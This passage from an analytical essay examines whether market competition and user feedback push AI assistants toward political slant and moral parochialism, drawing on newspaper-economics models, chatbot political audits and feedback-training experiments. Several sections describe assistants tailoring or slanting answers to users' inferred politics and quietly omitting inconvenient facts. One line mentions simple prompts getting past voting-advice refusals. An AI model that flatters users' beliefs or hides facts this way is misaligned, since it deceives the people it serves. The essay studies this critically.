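Here u is the basic value of having news and P is the price. The reader dislikes slant itself, to the degree χ, and dislikes news that conflicts with her belief, to the degree φ. Her preferred slant is s = φ(b − d)/(χ + φ), which makes the published news a weighted average of the facts and her belief. If she dislikes slant and conflict equally, she wants a report halfway between the facts and her belief.

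The outcome depends on how much readers differ as well as on how many newspapers compete for them.

| Readers | One newspaper | Two competing newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Want only accuracy | No slant | No slant, lower price |
| Share one bias | Slants toward it | Both slant toward it equally, lower price |
| Hold opposed beliefs | Slants toward the average reader | Slant in opposite directions, past the most extreme readers |

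A simple case shows why competing newspapers with divided readers can take positions more extreme than any reader's. Suppose readers' beliefs range evenly from −1 to 1, χ and φ both equal 1, and printing costs nothing. If the newspapers aim at beliefs equally far from the center, each can charge a price equal to the distance between their targets. A newspaper that moves outward loses some readers in the middle but can charge more, and at first the higher price more than makes up for the lost readers. The two effects balance when the targets are 3 apart, at −1.5 and 1.5. The most extreme readers still buy because the model assumes that they value news enough to prefer an exaggerated newspaper to none. If they value it less, the newspapers stay closer together.

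Mullainathan and Shleifer add that a monopolist who owned two newspapers would match readers' tastes but would not go beyond the most extreme of them, because it would have no rival to differentiate itself from. The same should hold for an AI company that adapts a single system to each user. But if rival companies sold left-wing and right-wing assistants, those assistants could, in this model, end up more extreme than their customers.

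The case where readers share one bias matters more for moral parochialism. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest foreign affairs as an example, since most people in a country may hold similar views of Russia, China or France. If nearly all of a country's customers put their compatriots' interests far ahead of foreigners', the model implies that rival AI companies will all cater to that preference, and that competition will lower prices without reducing the parochialism.

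A conscientious reader who buys two opposed newspapers can recover the full story, because each prints the facts that the other leaves out. But buying both doesn't help if they leave out the same facts. Likewise, a left-wing and a right-wing assistant might correct each other on taxes while both ignore how a tariff affects workers abroad.

All of this assumes that readers like to have their beliefs confirmed. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, the people who rated balanced political answers above slanted ones behaved more like readers who want accuracy. A seller would have no reason to slant answers for them, whether it was the only seller or one of two.

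### Agreement as a sign of quality

An outlet can also gain from slant when its readers want only the truth. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro argue that because readers can't observe an outlet's accuracy directly, they judge it partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. An outlet that wants a reputation for quality therefore has a reason to tell readers what they expect to hear.

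A small example, not from their paper, shows the size of the effect. A user thinks it 80% likely that a new tax raised unemployment. She has just started using an assistant, and thinks it equally likely that the assistant is always right or right only half the time. If it says the tax raised unemployment, she should raise her estimate that it is always right from 50% to 62%. If it says the tax didn't, she should lower that estimate to 29%. Her reasoning is correct given what she knows, and it doesn't depend on a desire for flattery.

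Now suppose the tax had no effect and the assistant's maker knows it. If the truth never comes out, the false answer gives the maker a better reputation. If it comes out, a correct answer raises her estimate to 67% and a false one drops it to zero. With these numbers, honesty gives the maker a better expected reputation if the chance of discovery is above about one third. The example assumes she doesn't suspect deliberate slant, but in Gentzkow and Shapiro's full model, some slant remains even though readers allow for it.

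Competition therefore has different effects in the two models. If people enjoy having their beliefs confirmed and hold different beliefs, a second seller makes slant worse. In the reputation model, where people want the truth, an independent rival can reduce slant because it may expose a false report. This model also fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people can mistake a flattering chatbot for an objective one.

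The risk of being proven wrong later can keep an assistant accurate about unemployment or the outcome of an election. It has much less effect on moral questions, because no statistic can show how much a refugee's interests should count. An assistant that treats those interests as nearly worthless to please its users might never face a correction that those users would accept. Reputation therefore does little to protect moral impartiality, even where it protects factual accuracy.

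### Readers' politics and owners' politics

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, tested whether customers or owners explain newspapers' slant. They began with phrases that one US party used much more than the other in Congress in 2005. For example, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro then measured how closely the news pages of 433 daily newspapers, which together had 74% of national daily circulation, matched each party's language.

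Readers' choices gave newspapers a financial reason to slant their coverage. Within a local market, newspapers that used more Republican language sold relatively better in postal areas where more political donations went to Republicans, and the same pattern held for Democratic language and donations to Democrats. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that the average newspaper would lose about 18% of its variable profit if it moved one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant, though this estimate is imprecise. On average, newspapers' actual slant was close to the most profitable one.

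Differences in readers' politics explained about 20% of the differences in measured slant between newspapers. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that about 63% of the variation in their slant index was measurement error, so readers' politics could account for roughly half of the real differences. To check that newspapers weren't simply shaping their readers' politics, they used local churchgoing, which predicts how an area votes and which newspapers probably didn't influence, and the result held.

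Owners explained only about 4% of the variation in slant, which Gentzkow and Shapiro couldn't distinguish from zero. Once they took location into account, two newspapers with the same owner were no more alike than two with different owners, and owners' political donations didn't predict slant either. The politics of local officials had no detectable effect, and Gentzkow and Shapiro found little reason to think that journalists' own views had one, partly for financial reasons. Salaries of reporters and editors come to about 10% of variable profit, so a newspaper that stood to gain 18% by matching its readers could afford to pay far more for staff willing to write that way.

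These findings support premise 3, but two features of the newspaper business limit what they imply for AI. First, nearly all the newspapers were local monopolies, so they slanted toward the average local reader, as Mullainathan and Shleifer's single seller does, and not because of pressure from a local competitor. Second, they could do this profitably because like-minded people tend to live near each other. A company that sells one assistant to a whole country can't find a single slant that fits so well, and would need personalization to match its users as closely as the newspapers matched their readers.

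Owners may also matter more in AI than in newspapers, because a few companies serve the whole AI market. Gentzkow and Shapiro note an exception among newspapers in earlier research. Newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from the Telecommunications Act of 1996 covered it more favorably. Researchers could look for the same pattern in AI models' answers about AI regulation.

### How American news left partisanship and returned

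*The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) traced the politics of daily newspapers in 152 large US cities. In 1870, 89% of the urban dailies that covered politics declared a party affiliation. By 1920, 62% called themselves independent, or 40% excluding those that used the labels "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic".

Newspapers also became less abusive. During the Crédit Mobilier bribery scandal of the 1870s, the Republican *Albany Evening Journal* dismissed the charges as a libel "invented by knaves". In a large collection of digitized newspapers, the word "slander" appeared about one twelfth as often as the neutral word "January" in the 1850s, but only one thirtieth as often by the 1920s. When the Teapot Dome scandal broke in that decade, Republican newspapers still left out some damaging stories, but they had mostly stopped abusing the accusers.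 By then, readers in most cities could find the missing stories in an independent newspaper.

Gentzkow and colleagues explain the change by comparing what a newspaper gained from suppressing an embarrassing story with what it gained from printing it. Suppressing the story might earn a party's money or government printing contracts, or please the newspaper's owner. Printing it would attract extra readers, each worth the advertising revenue per copy minus the cost of producing the copy. Between 1870 and 1910 the real price of newsprint fell by about four fifths, and by 1920 daily circulation per city resident had roughly tripled. As each reader became more profitable and the number of possible readers grew, political favors became less attractive by comparison. The independents' share of circulation grew fastest in the cities that grew most in population.

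Historians disagree about when and why US newspapers became independent of the political parties. *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of US Newspapers, 1880 to 1980* cites one historian who considered independent journalism well established by the mid-1880s and another who dated newspapers' break with the parties to 1896. The second emphasized the power of the parties themselves, so politics may have contributed to the change along with cheap paper.

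According to the commercial explanation, market growth drove out the slant that sponsors had paid for, but this doesn't show that readers disliked slant. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2011), in *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, found that households in the early 20th century preferred newspapers that shared their politics, and that newspapers catered to this taste while trying to differ from their competitors. A large market can therefore free an AI company from an owner's or a government's politics while still giving it a reason to cater to its customers' politics.

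From 1949, the US government's Fairness Doctrine required radio and television stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Part of the justification was that broadcast frequencies were scarce, so listeners couldn't rely on the market to supply every side. Critics said stations avoided controversial issues so they wouldn't have to give airtime to opposing views. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US broadcasting, repealed the doctrine in 1987, arguing partly that new technology had given Americans many other sources of news.

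Openly partisan outlets then multiplied on talk radio, cable television and the internet. Free Systems describes the same pattern on social media, where Bluesky serves the progressive left and Truth Social Donald Trump's supporters. The repeal probably wasn't the whole cause, because the doctrine applied only to holders of broadcast licenses. Cable channels and websites could have taken sides even if it had survived.

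Falling costs accompanied both the decline of partisan news and its return. One explanation is that the technologies behind them favored audiences of different sizes. Fast 19th-century presses were expensive to buy but cheap to run, which favored newspapers that could sell to readers of every party. Cable and the internet made it cheap to reach a small audience, so an outlet could earn enough from one side's supporters alone. AI combines these conditions, because a leading model is very expensive to build but adapting it for a particular audience costs little.

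### A neutral assistant and its rivals

A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows how much a better product protects a politically neutral company. Users' political positions, x, are spread evenly from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. Each user loses a = 0.5 units of value per unit of distance between his position and the assistant's. A neutral assistant stands at 0, and partisan rivals stand at −1 and 1. All the products cost the same, but the neutral assistant is better at everyday work by an amount q.

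A user on the right gets q − ax from the neutral assistant and −a(1 − x) from the right-wing one, and the payoffs on the left are symmetric. A user on either side leaves the neutral assistant if |x| is greater than (1 + q/a)/2. If the partisan rivals are replaced by one personalized assistant that matches every user exactly, nobody who switches to it loses value from political distance, so a user leaves the neutral assistant whenever a|x| is greater than q.

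| Quality lead of the neutral assistant (q) | Users who leave for partisan rivals | Users who leave for a personalized rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Practically all |
| 0.1 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.5 | None | None |

The personalized rival always takes twice as many users as the partisan pair, until the neutral assistant's quality lead is large enough to keep everyone. The extra users have moderate views. With a quality lead of 0.3, for example, a user at 0.7 chooses the neutral assistant over a partisan one, which is too extreme for him and works less well. But he would switch to a personalized assistant, because an exact match to his views is worth more to him than the 0.3. Personalization therefore threatens a neutral seller more than a partisan product does, at least when it is accurate. If the personalized rival misjudged every user's position by 0.2, it would take only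 20% of users at this quality lead, no more than the partisan pair.

Other assumptions change the result at least as much. If users cared half as much about political distance (a = 0.25), the neutral assistant would keep all of them with a quality lead of 0.3, against either kind of rival. If a were unchanged but the public were split into two camps at −0.9 and 0.9, the neutral assistant would lose everyone to the partisan rivals. And if users value balance for its own sake, as some of the ratings experiments suggest, that preference has an effect like raising q.

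The quality lead also protects the company with the better model if it personalizes its assistant. A wide lead therefore allows the company to stay neutral but doesn't guarantee that it will.

A morally impartial assistant may not stand at the center. Suppose the public places it at −0.5 because of its concern for foreigners, and it competes with an equally good neutral assistant at 0. If users choose the nearer one, the impartial assistant gets 37.5% of them. It would gain customers by moving toward the middle, as Hotelling's shops do, but that means giving foreigners' interests less weight. Competition for the middle can therefore favor political neutrality while working against moral impartiality.

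### How AI differs from news

The high cost of training a leading model is the main reason to expect AI companies to aim for a broad public. A company has to recover that cost from a very large number of customers, and it gives up many of them from the start if its assistant is openly partisan. Businesses and governments that want no politics in the product give it another reason to avoid taking sides.

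But a company can sell a partisan assistant without training its own model, much as He and colleagues built two opposed chatbots on a single model. A company that rents the model behind the neutral assistant starts with little or no quality disadvantage, which puts it near the top row of the table. It still depends on the model's owner, who can raise the price or forbid partisan use.

The low cost of tailoring answers also removes the older models' shared assumption that a seller can take only one position at a time. A shop can't stand at both ends of the street, and a newspaper that moves right to please some readers moves away from others. An AI company can give a conservative and a progressive different answers at the same time, so it no longer has to choose which of them to lose. However, both may stop trusting it if they compare answers.

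On the other hand, most people use assistants mainly for things other than politics, so political distance probably matters less to a typical user than it did to a newspaper reader. In the worked example, this makes *a* smaller, and even a modest lead in coding or writing could outweigh the political distance. The 18% of profit that newspapers stood to lose by choosing the wrong slant is therefore a poor guide to what an AI company would lose.

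An assistant's slant is also harder to catch than a newspaper's, because often only one person sees a reply, while rivals and thousands of readers see a front page. Free Systems adds that people treat AI as an adviser more than as a broadcaster and can't easily see how it put an answer together. In the reputation example, the seller gained from honesty only when the chance of discovery was above about a third, and for many private answers the chance must be far lower.

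Asking a second assistant would help if it leaned the opposite way from the first, as it helps the reader in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model to buy two newspapers with opposite slants. But if both assistants have learned the user's politics, they will tend to lean the same way and leave out the same facts. In the model, a reader with two sources slanted in the same direction learns only what the less slanted one reports. She might then take their agreement as confirmation.

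## Separate AI systems for opposed political groups

If sellers gain by matching their customers' values, AI values should come to follow those of each group or user, as premise 4 states. One way this can happen is that people on opposite political sides use separate systems. A company can build a partisan system on purpose, or a system can drift toward its users' politics as the company trains it on their feedback, even if nobody there intends this.

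### Assistants sold to conservatives

Elon Musk has promoted Grok as a "truth-seeking" alternative to "woke" chatbots. Gab, a right-wing social media site, advertises its assistant, Arya, as Christian and conservative, and Truth Social has an AI search tool called Truth Search. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes Arya and Truth Search as attempts by conservative social media companies to counter the liberal bias of mainstream chatbots.

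In late 2025, Brookings gave two political quizzes to these three assistants and four mainstream ones. The Political Compass Test has 62 questions and scores economic and social views separately. Pew's typology quiz has 16 questions and places people on a scale from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

| Assistant | Political Compass Test | Pew quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Arya | Most conservative of the seven on both scores | "Faith and flag conservative" |
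| Grok | Clearly to the right of its result in earlier research | "Establishment liberal" |
| Truth Search | Liberal on both scores | "Outsider left" |

Only Arya gave conservative answers on both quizzes, but its answers varied on 42.5% of the questions when Brookings asked each one three times, and it sometimes garbled replies such as "Strongly agree" into nonsense. Truth Search runs on Perplexity, and Truth Social seems to have changed little except the sources. The tool cited the same few conservative outlets for every question, including articles almost unrelated to the topic, but still gave liberal answers. A user who glanced at the links would think it more conservative than it was.

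### Open questions and forced choices

People rarely ask an assistant to fill in a quiz, so open questions are a better guide to what customers see. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a Washington Post test of six models in June 2026. The Post used the political questions from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall and asked for answers of no more than 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the full results, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the model versions.

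| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Arya, which had looked very conservative on the quizzes, gave purely left-leaning answers more often than Claude did. The Post supplied its own instructions to each model, while Brookings used the version of Arya that Gab sells to the public, so some of Arya's conservatism may come from instructions that Gab adds. Gab may also have changed the model between the two tests. Grok was the only model that often gave purely right-leaning answers. The most one-sided model was OpenAI's, even though OpenAI sells to a mass market and, by Hotelling's reasoning, has a strong incentive to stay near the middle.

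Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers despite the 30-word limit, so the limit alone can't explain why the other models took sides. Thirty words do leave little room for two sides of an argument, and Anthropic replied that Claude normally has more space to add context. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the results.

One of Gemini's balanced answers shows how far political neutrality can be from moral impartiality. When models were asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favor, which was that expansion could strengthen the US economy. A morally impartial assistant would weigh that gain against the harm to the people who live there, and the case for conquest would look very weak.

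A study before the November 2026 midterm elections found a much wider gap between products. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. Convovo instructed the models to name one candidate and not to hedge, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. Grok chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT chose Democrats in 97%. They picked the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

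Ordinary users wouldn't have seen these recommendations, because the consumer versions of both assistants declined the same request. Convovo used the models' APIs, which let developers build a model into their own software. The audit in CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) likewise found outright voting advice in only 2 of 576 answers from people's own ChatGPT accounts. Parikh says simple prompts could get past the refusals, and he expects the same leanings to affect less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election.

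At the request of the news site TechCrunch, Parikh repeated 30 of the races with web search turned off. GPT still chose Democrats in 24 races and a Republican in one, and declined to answer in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three. Its preference for Republicans seems to have come from what it searched for and read. With search on, Grok had cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. It had looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy more often than GPT, which searched more for healthcare and abortion.

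Instructions from Grok's maker may have influenced those searches. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that every request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers couldn't see or remove. Nobody outside the company knows whether that text mentions sources or politics.

### Why an assistant's politics can differ from its brand

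A company that wants to sell a conservative assistant has to start from a model that probably leans left. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) compared 20 conversational models in four ways, including how closely their wording matched each party's speeches in Congress and how favorably they described politicians on each side. All 20 leaned left on the combined measure, including an early version of Grok, which was the second least biased.

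Rozado found a milder political lean in models trained only to predict text, which suggests that later training strengthens it. He cautions that these models often answer incoherently, which makes any lean hard to measure. The Decoder suggests that Grok was trained on the same data as its rivals, or even on their answers.

xAI tried to move Grok to the right by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. Fortune (2025) reports that a version from July 2025 told Grok to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. The New York Times measured the effect of such changes by running Grok with its past system prompts and asking each version 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically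 pushed Grok’s answers* explains. By July 11, according to FlowingData (2025), more than half of the answers had moved right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A general instruction evidently doesn't shift all of a model's answers in the same direction.

Changing one answer is easier than changing a model's overall lean. Brookings reports that Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization, and that Musk called this an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it by morning. The next day's version named low birth rates instead. In the Post's test a year later, Grok took a purely right-leaning position on trans rights, matching Musk's. The Decoder sees this as a sign of deliberate intervention. A company can make its assistant conservative on the few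 topics its owner or customers care about most, while many of its other answers keep their usual lean.

Musk's complaints, rather than customers' ratings, seem to have prompted these changes. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that owners had little detectable effect on newspapers' slant, but Musk can have an answer from Grok changed overnight. Grok is therefore weak evidence that competition for users produces partisan AI, although Musk may also think conservative answers will sell.

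### The cost of a partisan model

Fine-tuning can change a model more thoroughly than instructions can, and it costs little. In an earlier brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado described a model called RightWingGPT that consistently gave right-leaning answers to political questions. The computing to fine-tune it cost $300.

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes two models fine-tuned to hold opposed political views, each on 30,000 to 35,000 short texts. LeftWingGPT learned from magazines such as *The Atlantic*, books by left-leaning authors and answers written by another model. The two models' results on four political tests moved in opposite directions, as intended. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) claims that as few as two to three dozen examples can shift a model's politics.

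Cheap training can produce uneven results. In Rozado's 2025 comparison, RightWingGPT used typically Republican phrases only slightly more than typically Democratic ones, while LeftWingGPT strongly favored Democratic phrases. Arya's erratic quiz answers suggest that a model can also become less dependable as it becomes more partisan. The main expense of a partisan assistant may therefore be keeping it as good as its rivals.

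Rozado expected more ideological variety once open models, which anyone can download and adapt, caught up with the leading companies' products. He feared people would then choose assistants that reinforce their beliefs. But he also thought a uniform left-wing lean was dangerous because it could divide society into people who trust AI and people who see it as a tool of manipulation. He recommended that companies keep their assistants neutral on lawful questions of value.

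### How feedback could drive two systems apart

Törnberg and colleagues describe how the market could divide without any openly partisan company. They call the process the centrifugal alignment spiral, and it needs three conditions:

1. People with different politics choose different systems.
2. Training on feedback from its own users changes a system's politics, and the change extends beyond the questions those users rated.
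3. People notice the resulting differences enough to take them into account when they next choose a system.

In an experiment by Heseltine and colleagues, Republicans favored Grok and Democrats favored Claude, which supports the first condition. Törnberg and colleagues tested the second by training pairs of models on feedback from simulated users. They used 500 questions from OpinionQA, which records how Democrats and Republicans answered Pew surveys. A model wrote eight answers to each question, each choosing one of the survey's options. Every simulated user marked the answer most popular in their party as best and the least popular as worst.

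The researchers trained two copies of the model on these preferences. One copy's audience was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's was the reverse. Afterward, both copies answered 160 new questions on which the parties differ sharply. The researchers did this five times for each of three models.

On average, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers to 40.9% of the new questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. Some of this difference may be random. The study didn't measure how often two copies trained separately on the same audience would give different answers. But in all 15 runs, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were more popular among Democrats than the other copy's, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

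With lighter training, the copies differed much less. After one pass through the data at a third of the learning rate, they differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. A company that updates its model cautiously might therefore see almost no political drift from a single update.

In a harder test, the researchers left one subject out of the training questions and then tested the copies only on that subject. The four subjects were foreign policy; government, democracy and media; economic policy and welfare; and culture, identity and immigration. The two copies of Qwen still differed on 39.8% of questions on average, and they kept at least about two thirds of the political gap between them. The effect was weaker in the other models. Mistral's politics carried over reliably only to economic policy and welfare, and GPT-OSS's copies gave different answers that often didn't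 follow party lines.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) found a similar effect in a much more capable model. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on right-leaning or left-leaning text about economics changed its answers on unrelated topics. When asked what it thought about Black people, one right-leaning version attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than discrimination. Customers might therefore change what an assistant says about outsiders without rating any answers on that subject. It is unclear how far this applies to foreigners, because only eight of Törnberg and colleagues' test questions were about foreign policy.

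Törnberg and colleagues also tested whether a company could prevent the split by pooling feedback. They used an even smaller Qwen model and replaced part of each audience with simulated users drawn from the general public.

| Share of users drawn from the general public | Questions the two copies answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

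Each figure comes from a single run. In a related experiment, a run with the same settings as the table's top row gave 26.9% instead of 31.9%, so differences of about five points may be due to chance. The overall drop of 28 points is too large to explain that way. In the related experiment, divergence rose from 20.6% to 26.9% and then 32.9% as the number of simulated users per question grew from 10 to 20 to 50. This result is less convincing because each step is only slightly larger than the difference between the two matching runs.

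Pooling ratings makes systems more alike, but it doesn't make them morally impartial. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to decide whose preferences define the shared target. If Democrats and Republicans both give foreigners' interests little weight, every system trained on their pooled ratings will learn to do the same.

### One cycle of the spiral

To see what repeated updates might do, Törnberg and colleagues built a simulation with 5,000 users and four AI systems. Every user has a fixed political position x between −1 on the left and 1 on the right, and most users are near −0.4 or 0.4. Each system has a position z on the same scale, and all four start near the center. The value of a system to a user is

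U = −α|x − z| + ρ

Here α is how strongly users respond to political fit. The bonus ρ applies only to the system that the user chose last time, and represents habit or the trouble of switching. The user picks each system with probability

P = e^U / (sum of e^U over all the systems)

so a better political fit makes a choice more likely but never certain. After everyone has chosen, each system moves according to

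new z = z + η(f − z) − λz

where f is the average feedback from its users, which equals their average position plus some random noise. The system moves toward its users at rate η, and λ pulls it back toward a neutral position at 0. This pull, called regularization, represents whatever a company does to keep its model from changing too much. The main simulation used α = 4, ρ = 0, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01.

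A version with two systems is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the systems stand at −0.1 and 0.1, half of the users are at −0.4 and half at 0.4, and there is no noise. For a user at 0.4, the right-hand system is 0.3 away and the left-hand one is 0.5 away, so their values are −1.2 and −2.0. She picks the right-hand system with probability e^−1.2 / (e^−1.2 + e^−2.0) = 0.69. By symmetry, 31% of the users at −0.4 pick it as well. The average position of its users is therefore 0.69 × 0.4 − 0.31 × 0.4 = 0.152, and its new position is

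0.1 + 0.05 × (0.152 − 0.1) − 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1016

The right-hand system has moved slightly to the right, and the left-hand one has moved left by the same amount. Users can now tell them apart a little more easily, so the next round of choices is slightly more partisan. After 100 cycles, the length of the simulation, the two systems would be at about −0.24 and 0.24, and they would eventually settle near −0.26 and 0.26. They stop short of the users' positions because each keeps some customers from the other side and regularization limits how far it moves. This outcome is milder than in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, where competing newspapers moved past their most extreme readers to avoid a price war.

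If users respond half as strongly to politics (α = 2), the result reverses. The user at 0.4 now picks the right-hand system with probability 0.60, and the average position of that system's users is 0.079. This average is closer to the center than the system is, so the system moves back to 0.098, and over many cycles the difference between the systems disappears.

### When small differences grow

In this two-system version, a small difference grows if α is greater than (1 + λ/η)/0.4. The threshold is 3 at the main settings and rises to 5 at λ = 0.05, the strong regularization setting that Törnberg and colleagues tested. If a company updates its model more slowly (a lower η), regularization has more effect and the threshold rises. The full simulation behaves similarly, with differences growing only when users respond strongly enough to politics and systems respond strongly enough to users.

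Heseltine and colleagues' experiment allows only a rough estimate of α, because it didn't measure how different the systems seemed to users. Törnberg and colleagues therefore calculated α under two assumptions about d, half the perceived difference in political distance.

| Gap between the parties' choices | α if d = 0.10 | α if d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points (first task) | 1.03 | 2.07 |
| 19.9 points (later task) | 2.02 | 4.03 |

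Only one of the four values is above 3, and the main simulation used roughly that value, which Törnberg and colleagues say is near the upper end of the plausible range. They present the spiral as possible under certain conditions, not as a forecast.

Habit makes growth easier, because a user who has found a system that suits his politics tends to stay with it. Even a weak preference can therefore separate the audiences over time. In Heseltine and colleagues' experiment, the rate of repeat choice was 71%. By a rough calculation for four systems, that rate would make political fit count for about 60% more in the long run, enough to raise the two values near 2 above the threshold. But the calculation treats all repeat choice as habit, so it probably overstates the effect.

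The simulation also shows that users sorting themselves among systems isn't enough to push the systems far apart. When Törnberg and colleagues let users choose as usual but randomly reassigned their feedback among the four systems, most of the separation disappeared. When the feedback stayed with each system, the final positions had a correlation of 0.974 with the starting ones. A model that began slightly to the right of its rivals would usually end up further to the right, without its company having planned it.

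### From the simulation to real products

The experiments used far stronger partisan sorting than anyone has observed among users of general assistants. In the simulation, an audience that is 90% from one party has an average position of 0.32. The 19.9-point gap corresponds to an audience split of about 60 to 40, with an average position of 0.08, a quarter as far from the center. The simulated users also agreed completely with others in their party, while real Democrats and Republicans often disagree among themselves. Most ratings of assistants presumably concern emails, code and other everyday tasks, which would dilute any political signal.

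Commercial companies also use much larger models and more elaborate training than Törnberg and colleagues, who trained models of up to 20 billion parameters. A more capable model might learn its users' politics from fewer clues, but its maker probably tests it for political bias before release, as Anthropic says it does.

No experiment has tested the third condition. Törnberg and colleagues didn't show their trained copies to real people, so they don't know whether users would notice the differences or switch systems because of them. They propose letting people choose between the two copies without knowing how the researchers trained them. A positive result would make the spiral much more credible, because the existing choice experiment used well-known products whose differences didn't come from this kind of training.

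Companies also disclose little about how they use feedback. A company that knew its users' politics could balance their ratings by giving more weight to the underrepresented side. But it can't easily add ratings from a rival's users, so this may not be enough if the companies attract different political groups. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference data, common evaluation standards and independent audits, though they expect companies to resist sharing data that gives them an advantage.

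The differences between today's products have explanations that don't involve customers' ratings, so the opposite preferences of Grok and GPT in the Convovo results aren't clear evidence of the spiral. Grok's preference for Republicans disappeared when it couldn't search the web, which would be unexpected if user feedback had trained the preference into the model. GPT's preference for Democrats persisted without web search, but the left-leaning text that most models learn from could explain that just as well.

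### Training one system on both groups

A company with customers on both sides can give each group the answers it prefers, rather than choosing between them or averaging their views. Törnberg and colleagues tested this by training a single copy of each model on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback. Every training example stated the user's party, so the model could learn what each group preferred.

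Mistral learned to do this to some extent. When told that the user was a Democrat or a Republican, it gave the two users different answers to about 19% to 24% of new questions, and the differences tended to follow party lines. Qwen changed only 3% to 4% of its answers, and GPT-OSS's results depended on the wording of the prompt. The researchers trained each model only once, so these differences between models may not replicate. Still, Mistral had diverged least when two audiences trained separate copies, and Qwen had diverged most. This is weak evidence that training shifts a model less as a whole when the model can adapt to individual users.

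Personalization could reduce the pressure for separate partisan systems, because the same product could satisfy both Democrats and Republicans. It could also add to the division if people first choose a system that suits their politics and the system then adjusts its answers further in the same direction. Pooling the two parties' feedback wouldn't prevent this, since Mistral learned to answer each party differently even when trained on an equal mix of feedback from both.

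## One AI system that answers each user differently

Under premise 4, AI values come to follow those of each group or user. This can happen within a single product if the assistant infers a user's politics from what she types or from earlier conversations, and adjusts its answers to match. In the experiment by Törnberg and colleagues, Mistral learned to do this from party labels. Commercial assistants also do it, though much more on some questions than on others.

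### What can change from user to user

Suppose two people ask the same assistant whether their country should admit more refugees. One has complained to it about immigration, and the other has mentioned volunteering with asylum seekers. The answers they receive could differ in four ways.

| What changes | For the user who complained | For the volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Opens by calling worry about the border reasonable | Opens by praising concern for refugees |
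| Emphasis | Starts with the cost of housing and ends with the dangers refugees flee | Starts with the dangers and ends with the cost |
| Moral stance | Citizens' interests come first | A refugee's safety counts as much as a citizen's |
| Factual claim | Refugees raise the crime rate | Refugees don't raise the crime rate |

An assistant can open in a friendlier way for one user without changing the rest of the answer. If it changes the emphasis, it can give each user a lopsided picture even when every sentence is true, as in Mullainathan and Shleifer's example of two newspaper stories about unemployment. If it changes its moral stance, it is morally impartial for one user and parochial for the other. If it changes a factual claim, it has told at least one of them something false.

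It also matters whether the user asked for the slant. Someone who requests the best conservative case for a border wall knows she is getting one side. Free Systems describes how an assistant can take a side without telling the user. In its example, a user asks whether the government should restrict gender-affirming care for minors, and the assistant sees from her history that she cares about trans inclusion. It gives her the best case against restriction and doesn't mention that several European countries have tightened their guidelines.

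Many users fall between these cases. A person who tells an assistant that she opposes abortion, so that it knows her better, hasn't asked it to agree with her.

When an AI tailors its answers to what it infers about a user, she can be worse off even if she expects it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models an adviser that aims for both accuracy and the user's perceived welfare, and so slants its advice toward what she would like to believe. A user who expects the slant can discount it, but she still learns less because the advice responds less to the facts. If she underestimates the slant, she takes the adviser's agreement as stronger evidence for her views than it is.

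### How training rewards agreement

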